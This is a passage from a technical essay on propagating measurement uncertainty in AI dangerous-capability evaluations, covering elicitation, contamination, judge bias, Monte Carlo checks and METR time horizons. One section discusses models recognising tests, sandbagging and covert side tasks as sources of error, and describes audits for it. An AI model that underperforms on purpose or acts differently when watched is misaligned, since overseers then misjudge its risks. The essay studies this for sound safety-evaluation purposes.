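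The evaluators in this example believe that the true score is between 50% and 60%. If they reported "50% ± 10 points", half the interval would be values they consider impossible, and the central estimate would be 5 points too low. JCGM describes the same situation in chemistry. A chemist who adds a reagent until a signal appears always adds slightly too much, and so should subtract the expected excess.

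If small shortfalls are more likely than large ones, half of a normal curve may describe them better than a flat range. When the full curve has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected shortfall is $0.80\sigma$ and its standard uncertainty is $0.60\sigma$. For $\sigma = 10\%$, the evaluators would raise the score by 8%, with an uncertainty of 6%. These figures are close to the 10% and 5.8% from the flat range, even though the most likely shortfall is now zero.

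### Too little effort to bring out ability

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's ability, including by prompting, giving the model tools, and fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of task). Too little elicitation makes a capability score too low. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. In these results, changing the elicitation affected performance on certain agent tasks much more than switching between model versions did.

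Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough measure of how much limited elicitation can lower a score. The model scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the command-line test, under the standard time limits. Anthropic suspected that these limits hid some of the model's ability and that some tasks were ambiguous. It reran the test with the latest task fixes and a four-hour limit, roughly four times the original, and the score rose to 92.1%. This is a relative increase of 12%, but some of it may come from the task fixes, which don't count as elicitation. The effect of elicitation can be much larger. On AISI's simulated network, a bigger token budget improved performance by up to 59%.

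How much elicitation effort is enough depends on the attacker. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires evaluators to extrapolate from their own elicitation resources to those of the attackers in its threat models. The assessment gave the developer 75% on this point and recommended more detail on the resources it assumes attackers have. Without that detail, nobody can check how large a correction the extrapolation makes.

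Some shortfalls are simple to remove. A model with its usual safety training may refuse biological questions, and a refusal looks like inability. Anthropic therefore also runs such tests on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, whose results need no correction for this effect.

### Questions the model has seen in training

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, usually makes a score too high. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* measured the effect by training models from scratch on web text mixed with different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies and the size of the model. Even a single copy reduced a model's prediction error below the level it would approach with unlimited training on clean data. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect.

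Developers try to filter test questions out of training data, but filters that look for matching text can miss a reworded question. *Soft contamination* searched about 260 gigabytes of the training data of Olmo 3, a language model, for passages with the same meaning as benchmark questions. It found high rates of these near-duplicates despite the developer's standard filtering.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated the effect of contamination on three versions of SWE-bench, a test of software repairs. A Claude model compared each solution with the official one and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorised the answer. Anthropic then removed every problem for which any compared model's solution looked memorised, between 8% and 15% of each test. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, originally between 9.5 and 24.4 points, shrank by at most 3.5 points. So contamination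 doesn't explain the improvement, but it can still matter for an uncertainty budget. A score of 93.9% on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified has a sampling uncertainty of about 1.1 points, about a third of that 3.5-point shift.

Anthropic used a different method for CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. Most of its questions and answers appeared in the training data, so Anthropic altered 100 questions to change their answers while keeping the difficulty about the same. Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals, which rules out a large effect from memorisation. Memorisation may still have had a small effect, because a score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard uncertainty of 3.6 points. For a third test, MMMU-Pro, Anthropic found many of the images in the training data, could not determine how much this affected the score, and left the result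 out.

A score that is too high leads to unnecessary safeguards, which is the less dangerous mistake. But if contamination inflates the earlier model's score in a ratio such as $S$, the new model's relative improvement looks too small.

### A model that recognises the test

A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and its score would then be too low. Recognising the test could also make the score too high, if the model attempts things in an apparent simulation that it would refuse to do for a real user. An evaluator may therefore not even know whether the score is too high or too low.

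Models can often distinguish tests from real use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely to distinguish the two, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into words. In a long simulated conversation with a distressed user, the tool produced phrases about scoring and evaluation, although neither the prompts nor the model's replies had mentioned a grader. Counting how often a model's output states that it is in a test will therefore miss some cases.

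Anthropic looked for sandbagging by having a model grade 500 transcripts from biological tests and 300 from cyber tests. No transcript scored above 1 out of 10 for considering or performing sandbagging. If 0.4% of transcripts had contained sandbagging that the grader could recognise, the chance of finding none in a sample of 800 would have been only about 4%, so recognisable sandbagging is probably very rare. The audit is much weaker evidence against hidden sandbagging, especially since Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing a covert side task without detection. The evaluator cannot tell from either finding how many percentage points to add to the score.

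### A test that is easier or harder than the real task

The factor $t$ in the invented developer's formula corrects for this effect. The crude value of 0.56 from two trials suggests that a written test can overstate uplift. An unrealistic test can also understate ability, for instance when ambiguous instructions cause failures that a real attacker would avoid.

A score can be hard to use when the developer has no measurement of this kind of error. Anthropic tested whether a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, and the score reached the range associated with Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. That caution is reasonable, since simulated people might be easier or harder to persuade than real ones. However, the score could still be right, so any decision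 has to allow for the possibility that the model reached the threshold.

### When stages share an error

The formulas so far leave out the cross terms, which stay when two inputs share a source of error. The average product of two inputs' deviations is their covariance, $u(x_i, x_j)$. Including it gives equation 13 of the GUM:

$$u^2(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^2\,u^2(x_i) + 2\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N} c_i c_j\,u(x_i, x_j).$$

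Dividing the covariance by both standard uncertainties gives the correlation coefficient $r_{ij}$, which runs from −1 to +1. Equation 16 is the same law written with correlations:

$$u^2(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^2\,u^2(x_i) + 2\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N} c_i c_j\,u(x_i)\,u(x_j)\,r_{ij}.$$

JCGM illustrates the effect of a shared error with ten resistors of 1,000 ohms each. A laboratory calibrates all ten against one standard resistor, whose value has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and then connects them in series to make 10,000 ohms. If the stated value of the standard is 0.1 ohm too high, all ten calibrated values are also 0.1 ohm too high, and their total is 1 ohm too high. The correct standard uncertainty of the total is therefore 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm, whereas the formula for independent errors gives only √10 × 0.1 = 0.32 ohm.

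Comparing each resistor with the standard may also introduce an independent error. Suppose each of these errors has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, the same as the standard's. The correlation between any two resistors is then only 0.5, but the uncertainty of the total rises only from 1 ohm to √(1 + 0.1) = 1.05 ohms, because the independent errors largely cancel across ten resistors while the shared error adds up.

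If six stages are multiplied, each with a hypothetical relative uncertainty of 10%, and every pair of stages has correlation $r$, the same arithmetic gives the product a relative variance of $6 \times 0.01 \times (1 + 5r)$.

| Correlation between stages | Relative uncertainty of the product |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 24% |
| 0.2 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 1 (one judge's error is common to all) | 60% |

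Even a correlation of 0.2 doubles the variance. JCGM allows an evaluator to treat a covariance as insignificant when there is too little information to estimate it. This is a risky default for a chain of multiplied stages, because stages that share a judge or experts will usually err in the same direction. An evaluator who can't estimate the correlation could report the results for correlations of 0 and 1.

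A judge that is lenient in general shifts every stage the same way, while errors about particular answers differ from stage to stage and partly cancel. Messing had three models judge whether 141 answers were safe, and calculated that using just one of them would raise the variance by 106%, and so the standard uncertainty by 44%. Those judges disagreed mostly about particular answers and hardly at all about the overall share of safe ones. In Messing's test on political ideology, however, general differences between judges caused 73% of the variance that a developer could exploit by choosing a configuration. An evaluator can find out which kind of error dominates by having a second judge grade a sample from each stage and checking whether the differences all have the same sign.

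### Shared errors in a ratio

In a ratio, the second input has an exponent of −1, so the covariance term is negative. If two scores have relative uncertainties $v_1$ and $v_2$, the relative variance of their ratio is

$$v_1^2 + v_2^2 - 2r\,v_1v_2.$$

If each score has an uncertainty of 10%, their ratio has an uncertainty of 14% if the errors are independent, 4.5% if their correlation is 0.9, and zero if it is 1. An error that multiplies both scores by the same factor cancels in the ratio.

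When Anthropic extended Terminal-Bench's time limit and fixed its tasks, Mythos Preview's score rose by 12% and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose by 10%, from 68.3% to 75.3%. The ratio between the two scores rose only from 1.20 to 1.22. An evaluator who needs a ratio, like the invented developer with $S$, should therefore test both models under the same conditions, even if they are imperfect.

Some shared causes of error don't cancel, such as the judge's mistakes that distorted the ratio of raw scores in the invented example. Contamination may affect two models differently, because a newer model's training data is more likely to include discussions of an older test. A judge may also treat models unequally. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded the same transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that a Claude model had written them. This small bias would not cancel in a comparison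 between Claude and another company's model.

### Making the common cause an input

Estimating fifteen correlations between six stages would be hard. JCGM's alternative is to write the common cause into the formula as a separate input. For the resistors, the standard's value becomes an input with a sensitivity coefficient of 10, and the ten comparisons become separate inputs with independent errors.

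For the six stages, write each success rate as $p_k = J \times q_k$, where $J$ is a factor for the judge's general leniency and $q_k$ has only the stage's own error. Then

$$P = J^6 \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_6.$$

The rule for products of powers now applies without covariance terms, and the exponent of 6 on $J$ measures how strongly the judge affects the result. In a ratio of two scores from the same judge, $J$ would cancel, so its exponent would be 0.

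This version also shows which uncertainty to reduce first. Suppose $J$ has a relative uncertainty of 8% and each $q_k$ has 6%, which combine to 10% per stage. The product has a relative uncertainty of √(0.48² + 6 × 0.06²), or 50%. Halving the uncertainty of all six $q_k$ would reduce this only to 49%, while halving the uncertainty of $J$, the judge factor, would reduce it to 28%. An evaluator who saw only six separate figures of 10% would have no reason to start with the judge.

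Stages can also share an expert's errors. If one person estimates every stage, that person's general optimism or pessimism affects all the estimates. The SaferAI simulation of cyber risk partly accounts for this by drawing all the factors in each run from a single expert's distributions.

### Putting a number on an unknown bias

All of this requires a standard uncertainty for each effect, but for some effects nobody has measured one. An evaluator might reasonably object that a standard deviation for hidden sandbagging would be a guess. This bias has one fixed value for a given model and test, and repeated runs don't reveal it. An invented figure also looks as credible in an uncertainty budget as a measured one.

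JCGM replies that anyone who thinks a significant offset may exist has some reason for thinking so, and that this knowledge is enough to set up a probability distribution, however simple. Leaving the effect out still assigns the bias a value of exactly zero with no uncertainty, which is hardly the most defensible guess for sandbagging in a model that can recognise tests.

This reply is convincing for effects whose size is limited and roughly known. JCGM's example is a calculation that cuts off a long mathematical series, where one can estimate how large the missing terms might be. Elicitation and contamination now resemble this case, because measurements like those on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench give at least a plausible range. Hidden sandbagging does not, because a model could in principle conceal any amount of ability. The evaluator's choice of range would therefore determine the total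 uncertainty, and the measured inputs would hardly matter. JCGM recommends getting more data when a component that rests only on assumed bounds contributes a lot to the total uncertainty.

Until the data exist, the evaluator can keep such an effect out of the budget and report the result under several stated assumptions. Anthropic did something similar with contamination when it recalculated the SWE-bench scores for every possible strictness of its filter, instead of defending a single cut-off. The invented developer, with an estimate of 1.99 and a threshold of 3, could publish a table like this:

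| Scenario (all invented) | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|
| As estimated | 1.99 |
| New model's score is 3.5 points too high because of contamination | 1.81 |
| Better elicitation would raise the new model's score by 12% | 2.23 |
| Real conditions don't reduce uplift ($t = 1$) | 2.48 |
| Both of the last two | 2.78 |
| Better elicitation would raise the new model's score by 59% | 3.16 |

The first four changes leave the model below the threshold, and the last puts it above. The developer can then focus on whether its elicitation could have missed that much, a narrower question than how uncertain the whole estimate is.

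Scenarios have weaknesses too. They come without probabilities, so a decision-maker has to judge how seriously to take each one. A developer could also omit the scenario that crosses the threshold. A break-even value is harder to manipulate because it depends only on the formula, the estimates and the threshold. In the invented example, the ratio reaches 3 if the new model's true score is 62.5% instead of 41.3%. If sandbagging alone explained the difference, the model would have had to deliberately fail about 42 of the 200 tasks, a third of those it could solve. Reviewers can search the transcripts for deliberate failures on that scale, even though nobody can say how likely they are.

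## Testing whether the linear approximation holds

Every calculation so far has replaced the formula with a straight line near the estimates. This does little harm when the inputs are uncertain by a percent or so. The inputs to a dangerous-capability estimate may be uncertain by 20%, 30% or more, and most formulas curve over a range that wide. The curvature can make the stated uncertainty too small, bias the estimate, or change the chance that the true value is above the threshold. An evaluator can check for these problems with some algebra or a few seconds of computing.

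### Conditions for using the law

In a 2008 supplement to the GUM, JCGM set out the conditions for using the law of propagation of uncertainty. No conditions apply when a formula only adds its inputs, each multiplied by a constant, because the law then gives the right standard uncertainty whatever distributions the inputs have.

For the linear approximation to hold, a nonlinear formula must be smooth near the estimates, with no jumps or corners, and the terms the approximation leaves out must be negligible. If they aren't, the evaluator has to add them, and the inputs in those terms must be independent and normally distributed. The normality requirement corrects the GUM, which had treated symmetry as enough.

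For a 95% interval to be correct, the distribution of the result must also be close to normal, which the standard uncertainty doesn't require. Even a simple sum may not meet this condition. JCGM's example adds four quantities with flat distributions, one of them ten times as wide as each of the others. The law gives the right standard uncertainty, 10.1, and a 95% interval of ±19.9. The correct interval is ±17.0, because the wide input dominates the sum and a flat distribution has no tails. The interval can be wrong for the same reason in an evaluation if most of the variance comes from the estimate of one expert who gave only an upper and a lower limit.

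### Second-order terms

When the curvature matters, the evaluator can keep more terms of the Taylor expansion. For independent, normally distributed inputs, JCGM adds these terms to the variance:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right)^2+\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j^2}\right]u^2(x_i)\,u^2(x_j).$$

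Each extra term contains two variances multiplied together, so it shrinks quickly as the inputs become more precise. If every input has a relative uncertainty $r$, the extra terms are roughly $r^2$ times the size of the first-order ones. This ratio is 0.01% when $r$ is 1% and 9% when $r$ is 30%, and in some formulas it is several times larger. The derivatives can be tedious to work out by hand, but *On Higher Order Corrections for Propagating Uncertainties* (Wang and Iyer, 2005) provides a computer program that does it.

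Curvature also shifts the estimate. If a formula curves upwards, a high input raises the result by more than an equally low input reduces it, so the average result is above the result calculated from the average inputs. A draft amendment to the GUM from JCGM corrects for this by adding

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\,u^2(x_i)$$

to the estimate, again for independent normal inputs. The amendment is dated 25 July 2025 and marked as a committee draft, so an evaluator should confirm that JCGM has adopted it before citing it as part of the GUM. The mathematics doesn't depend on its status.

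The correction can be large when one input has a high exponent. In the six-stage product with a shared judge, the judge's leniency $J$ enters as $J^6$ and has a relative uncertainty of 8%. The correction is then ½ × 6 × 5 × 0.08², or 9.6% of the estimate. An evaluator who multiplied the six success rates without adding the correction would get an estimate almost a tenth too low.

### How products behave

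For a product of independent factors, no approximation is necessary. Let factor $i$ have mean $\mu_i$ and relative uncertainty $r_i$. The average of its square is $\mu_i^2(1 + r_i^2)$, and for independent factors the average of a product is the product of the averages. The exact relative variance of the product is therefore

$$\left[\frac{u(y)}{y}\right]^2 = (1+r_1^2)(1+r_2^2)\cdots(1+r_N^2) - 1.$$

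Multiplying out the brackets gives the linear rule's sum of $r_i^2$, plus all the products of two or more of the $r_i^2$. The linear rule always understates the uncertainty of such a product, because these extra terms are all positive. The estimate itself needs no correction, because a product is linear in each factor when the others are held fixed.

| Relative uncertainty of each stage | Three stages: linear | Three stages: exact | Six stages: linear | Six stages: exact |
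|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 17% | 24% | 25% |
| 20% | 35% | 35% | 49% | 52% |
| 30% | 52% | 54% | 73% | 82% |
| 50% | 87% | 98% | 122% | 168% |

The linear rule works well for three stages with relative uncertainties of up to about 30% each, and for six stages with up to about 20% each. Beyond those limits, the standard deviation itself is a poor summary of the uncertainty. For example, a normal curve with a relative uncertainty of 82% puts 11% of its probability below zero, but a success rate or an uplift ratio cannot be negative.

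The bottom row of the table can't apply to stages with high success rates. A probability cannot exceed 1, so an estimate of 90% can have a relative uncertainty of at most 33%, and an evaluator who enters 50% for such a stage has made a mistake.

### Where the approximation fails

Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its runs on AISI's network, and the binomial formula gives the resulting success rate of zero an uncertainty of zero. If this stage is part of a chain, the product of the stage probabilities is also zero. So is the propagated uncertainty, because every other stage has a sensitivity coefficient of zero, and this stage's own coefficient multiplies an uncertainty of zero. The law would therefore imply that the attack was certain to fail. The evaluator can get a plausible upper bound on the success rate by finding the rate $p$ that would produce ten failures in a row only 5% of the time.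 Solving $(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$ gives 26%. Lowering this bound to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

Dividing by an uncertain quantity is safe only if that quantity is well away from zero. When second-order terms are included, a normally distributed denominator with a relative uncertainty of 10% gives its reciprocal a relative uncertainty of 10.4%. The reciprocal's uncertainty rises to 23% when the denominator's is 20%, and to 39% when it is 30%, where the next terms in the series increase it further.

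The correction for a judge's mistakes divides by $D = Se + Sp - 1$. The invented judge has a $D$ of 0.75 with a standard uncertainty of 0.047, so its $D$ is 16 standard uncertainties above zero. One of the judges that Fiedler tested had a $D$ of only 0.09 for one model. If an evaluator estimated such a $D$ from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, its standard uncertainty would be about 0.07, and there would be roughly a 10% chance that the judge was no better than chance. The corrected score would then have no finite standard deviation, because $D$ could be arbitrarily close to zero, but the linear rule would still give a finite uncertainty.

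The linear approximation can fail near the ends of the S-shaped logistic curve that evaluators often use to convert a score into a probability. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle, while the log-odds, $z = \ln[p/(1-p)]$, change linearly with the score. Suppose a hypothetical model has estimated log-odds of −4, or a 1.8% chance of success, with a standard uncertainty of 1.5 in the log-odds. The slope of the curve there is $p(1-p)$, or 0.018, so the linear rule gives an uncertainty of 2.6 percentage points and a 95% interval from −3% to 7%. Converting the ends of the log-odds interval to probabilities instead gives 0.1% to 26%. The average probability over the uncertainty in the log-odds is 4.4%, more than twice the point estimate.

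This failure is a particular problem for planning, because the small slope gives the stage a small sensitivity coefficient. An uncertainty budget would then show little benefit from measuring the score better, although the model could plausibly succeed a quarter of the time. In the middle of the curve, the linear rule overstates the uncertainty instead. At log-odds of 0, the same input uncertainty gives a standard deviation of 37.5 percentage points by the linear rule, but the true value is about 27.

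If the formula's first derivative with respect to an input is zero at the estimate, the linear rule gives that input no weight. JCGM illustrates this with the calibration of a microwave power meter, where the result is the sum of the squares of two inputs. Both inputs have an estimate of zero and a standard uncertainty of 0.005. The linear rule gives a result of zero with no uncertainty, but the correct mean and standard uncertainty are both 0.00005.

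Including second-order terms gives the right uncertainty here but the wrong interval, because a normal curve centred on zero gives a 50% probability that a sum of squares is negative, which is impossible. JCGM warns that zero is in the middle of the range that interests engineers, and that testing software only at values far from zero would not reveal the problem.

The linear approximation also fails when an evaluator tunes a test setting to get the highest score, because the slope at a maximum is zero. Suppose a developer tunes its harness on an earlier model and reuses it for a new one, whose best setting may differ. If a setting that is off by one standard uncertainty lowers the score by 3 points, and the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best setting, the new model's score is on average 3 points too low, with a standard uncertainty of 4.2 points, while the linear rule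 gives zero for both.

A decision about safeguards is a step function of the estimate $Y$, with the answer "no" below the threshold of 3 and "yes" above it. The function is flat at the invented estimate of 1.99, so the law of propagation would give the decision an uncertainty of zero. Higher-order terms don't help, since every higher derivative is zero there too. The evaluator therefore has to use the law only to find the uncertainty of $Y$, and then calculate the probability that $Y$ exceeds 3 from its whole distribution.

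### What logarithms can fix

Taking logarithms turns a product or ratio of positive quantities into a sum or difference, to which the propagation law applies without conditions. In the laboratory trial of novices, a symmetric interval for the ratio of success rates extended below zero. Treating the ratio's relative uncertainty of 65% as the standard uncertainty of its logarithm gives an interval of 0.22 to 2.83, close to the published interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

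| Problem | Does a log scale fix it? | What else works |
|---|---|---|
| Large uncertainties in a product or ratio of positive quantities | Yes | The exact product formula, for the standard uncertainty |
| No successes | No, because zero has no logarithm | A Bayesian distribution for the success rate |
| Judge correction with $D$ near zero | No, because $D$ is a difference and could be negative | A better judge |
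| S-shaped curve | Only at the low end | Log-odds, which work at both ends |
| Zero first derivative | No | Monte Carlo propagation |
| Threshold | No, but it often gives a better distribution for $Y$ | The share of Monte Carlo draws above the threshold |

Taking logarithms does not turn the hypothetical developer's alternative formula, $Y = 1 + (U-1) \times S \times t$, into a sum, because the formula adds a constant to a product. Also, $U - 1$ is negative if the model makes people perform worse, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. An evaluator could still take logarithms of $S$ and $t$, but would need another way to handle $U - 1$ and the added constant.

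### Monte Carlo propagation

A simulation does not use the linear approximation. The evaluator gives each input a probability distribution, draws one value at random from each distribution, and puts the values into the formula. After many repetitions, the average of the results is the estimate, and their standard deviation is its standard uncertainty. For a 95% interval, the evaluator sorts the results and cuts off 2.5% at each end. The share of results above 3 is the probability that $Y$ exceeds 3.

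JCGM recommends at least 200,000 draws for a 95% interval. A million draws take a few seconds on an ordinary computer if the formula is simple. In an adaptive version, the evaluator runs batches of 10,000 draws until the estimate, the uncertainty and both ends of the interval have settled. If each calculation is slow, JCGM suggests using 50 or 100 draws to find the mean and standard deviation, and assuming a normal distribution. This is less reliable but still accounts for the formula's curvature.

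The method has much weaker requirements than the linear rule. The formula must be continuous near the estimates but need not be differentiable, and the inputs can have any distribution. Shared errors are also easy to include. If one judge grades six stages, the evaluator draws the judge's error $J$ once per round and uses that value in all six.

Simulation can't provide a reliable standard deviation if the result has no finite one, as with a judge whose $D$ may be zero. The calculated value then doesn't settle as the evaluator adds draws. The evaluator can still compute an interval, although it may be too wide to be useful. Simulation also doesn't correct errors in the formula or the inputs.

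The evaluator also has to supply more information, because a standard uncertainty alone doesn't determine a distribution. JCGM assigns a normal distribution when only an estimate and its standard uncertainty are known, and a flat one when only an upper and a lower limit are known. The normal distribution is unsuitable for a very uncertain positive quantity, because with a relative uncertainty of 65%, 6% of the draws would be negative.

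JCGM considers checking the conditions for the linear rule one by one usually harder than running a simulation. It therefore recommends doing both calculations in doubtful cases and comparing the intervals:

1. Calculate a 95% interval with the linear rule.
2. Calculate one by simulation.
3. Decide how many digits of the standard uncertainty are meaningful, and take half a unit in the last of them as the tolerance. For an uncertainty of 0.8, with one meaningful digit, the tolerance is 0.05.
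4. Compare the lower ends of the two intervals, then the upper ends. If neither pair differs by more than the tolerance, the linear result is valid for this problem and for sufficiently similar ones.

The simulation should be accurate to a fifth of the tolerance, which takes about 25 times as many draws as accuracy to the full tolerance. A successful check applies only to the interval tested, so agreement on the 95% interval does not establish agreement on the 99% interval.

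JCGM's example of calibrating a weight fails this test. The linear rule gives a standard uncertainty of 0.054 mg, while simulation gives 0.075 mg, 40% more. The formula multiplies a difference in air density by a term for the difference between two metals. Both differences are estimated to be zero, so the linear rule ignores their uncertainties. Including second-order terms raises the uncertainty to 0.075 mg, and the result passes.

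Even though simulation takes little compute, the linear rule is still useful, mainly because an evaluator can start from a target precision for the final estimate and solve for the precision each input needs. The rule also shows directly how much each input contributes to the uncertainty, whereas a simulation only shows the result of one set of assumptions. An evaluator can plan with the linear rule and use a simulation to check the plan.

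### The invented example

The invented developer can now combine its three inputs. Suppose their relative uncertainties are 20% for $U$, 14% for $S$, and 30% for $t$. The figure for $U$ is near the low end of the plausible range for Anthropic's trials, the figure for $S$ comes from the benchmark calculation, and the figure for $t$ comes from experts.

The linear rule gives a relative standard uncertainty of √(0.04 + 0.0196 + 0.09), or 38.7%. The exact formula gives √(1.04 × 1.0196 × 1.09 − 1), or 39.5%, so the linear approximation is nearly exact for the standard uncertainty. The estimate is 1.99 with a standard uncertainty of 0.77.

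The linear 95% interval, however, fails JCGM's test. Assuming the result is normally distributed, the interval runs from 0.48 to 3.49. Drawing all three inputs from normal distributions and multiplying them gives roughly 0.7 to 3.7. If the inputs instead have log-normal distributions (normal on a logarithmic scale) with the estimates as medians, the interval is 0.94 to 4.19. Both ends of the linear interval differ from those of each alternative by more than the tolerance of 0.05. Its upper end is too low in both cases, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

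The chance that the true ratio exceeds the threshold of 3 also depends on what the three point estimates mean:

| Distribution (all inputs invented) | What the point estimates are | Chance that $Y$ exceeds 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve for $Y$, from the linear rule | Means | 9% |
| Normal distributions for the inputs | Means | 10% |
| Log-normal distributions for the inputs | Means | 10% |
| Log-normal distributions for the inputs | Medians | 14% |
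| Log-normal distributions for the inputs | Most likely values | 24% |

The shape of the distributions makes little difference. As long as the point estimates are means, the answer is 9% or 10%. Most of the increase to 14% comes from treating the point estimates as medians, which raises the means of the log-normal distributions. Treating them as most likely values raises the means further.

The 14% seems the most defensible figure for this developer. $U$ and $S$ are ratios, and the usual interval for a ratio is symmetric on a log scale, with the estimate as its median. For $t$, the developer should ask the experts what they meant by 0.8. If they think 0.8 is as likely to be too high as too low, it is a median. If it is the value they consider most likely, as in the SaferAI method, the developer needs to convert it.

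How well the experts judge their own uncertainty matters even more. Doubling the uncertainty of $t$ from 30% to 60% raises the chance from 14% to 25% with log-normal inputs and medians, and from 9% to 22% on a normal curve. The developer should therefore check whether the 30% is realistic before spending long on the choice of curve.

### Time horizons near the top of a test set

METR's time horizons show how wide and lopsided a real interval can be. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

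Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the fitted curve for a task of length $t$ as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

Setting $p$ to one half gives a horizon of $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. This formula has two of the features that can make the linear rule inaccurate, a power and an uncertain denominator. The slope $\beta$ is hard to estimate when a model solves nearly every task in the test set, because there are few failures to show how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

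The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had this problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated benchmark and advises against taking the 12 hours literally. The benchmark has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and METR had only guesses of how long many of the long ones take humans.

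An evaluator who assumed a normal distribution would calculate from this interval a standard uncertainty of (66 − 5.3)/3.92, or 15.5 hours, which is larger than the estimate. A log scale reduces the asymmetry but doesn't remove it. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower end, and the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. If the interval had the same lower end but were symmetric on a log scale, its upper end would be 27 hours.

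This matters when the estimate is compared with a threshold. Suppose a policy required stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours. A log-normal distribution with a median of 12 hours and the same overall width as the interval gives a 3% chance of exceeding 40 hours. If the evaluator matches the upper half of the interval instead, the chance is 8%.

The interval also leaves out much of the uncertainty about how to analyse the data. METR (2026) found that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models approached the top of the task suite. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

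Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and estimated the shape of this relationship from the data. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to linear in the logarithm elsewhere. In the flat region, a small error in a model's success rate causes a large error in its horizon. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is also a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Using a log scale therefore doesn't guarantee a linear relationship, and an evaluator should plot the data to check.

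The human times have errors, which METR's analysis treats as zero. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, propagated these errors through to the horizons and found that the intervals widened by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Shared errors cancel when one compares horizons, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon, but a capability threshold usually depends on a single horizon.

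Adding longer tasks is the most direct remedy. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. By May the tasks were again too short for the models, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

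An evaluator who wants to use a time horizon as one stage in a chain should keep a full set of resampled horizons, not just an estimate and a standard deviation. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so the evaluator can produce this set by resampling the tasks and refitting the curve each time. The simulation then draws from the stored values, so the long upper tail carries through to the threshold. JCGM recommends the same approach for any result that becomes an input to a later calculation.

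## Working back from the threshold to the precision each stage needs

An evaluator can also apply the law of propagation in reverse, starting with the uncertainty allowed in the final estimate and dividing it among the stages. That allowance depends on how far the estimate is from the threshold and how often the evaluator is willing to make each kind of wrong decision.

### Two wrong decisions and the guard band

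JCGM's 2012 guide to checking products against a specification names two errors. False acceptance means passing an item that doesn't meet the specification, and false rejection means failing one that does. For a dangerous capability, false acceptance is judging a model below the threshold when it is above it, and false rejection is the reverse. (Engineers also call a false acceptance a "false positive". AI evaluators would usually take that phrase to mean the opposite error, so it is best avoided.)

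The guide calls the probability of false acceptance the consumer's risk and the probability of false rejection the producer's risk, naming each after the party the error usually harms. Similarly, if an AI developer wrongly clears a model, the public bears most of the harm. If the developer applies safeguards to a model that didn't need them, it pays for them and its users face needless refusals.

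The simplest rule is to compare the estimate directly with the threshold. If the estimate is just below the threshold, there is then almost a 50% chance that the true value is above it. To reduce that chance, the evaluator can add a guard band, a margin between the threshold and the highest estimate that still counts as a pass. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, a guard band of 1.645 standard uncertainties limits the chance of false acceptance to 5%. A common industrial default is two standard uncertainties, which limits that chance to 2.3%.

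For a ratio it makes sense to set the guard band on a log scale. With a threshold $T$ and a standard uncertainty $u$ in the logarithm, the highest passing estimate is

$$A = T\,e^{-1.645u}.$$

The hypothetical developer has a threshold of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.387, so $A$ is 1.59. Its estimate of 1.99 exceeds $A$, so the developer would have to treat the model as if it had reached the threshold, even though there is an 86% chance that it hasn't.

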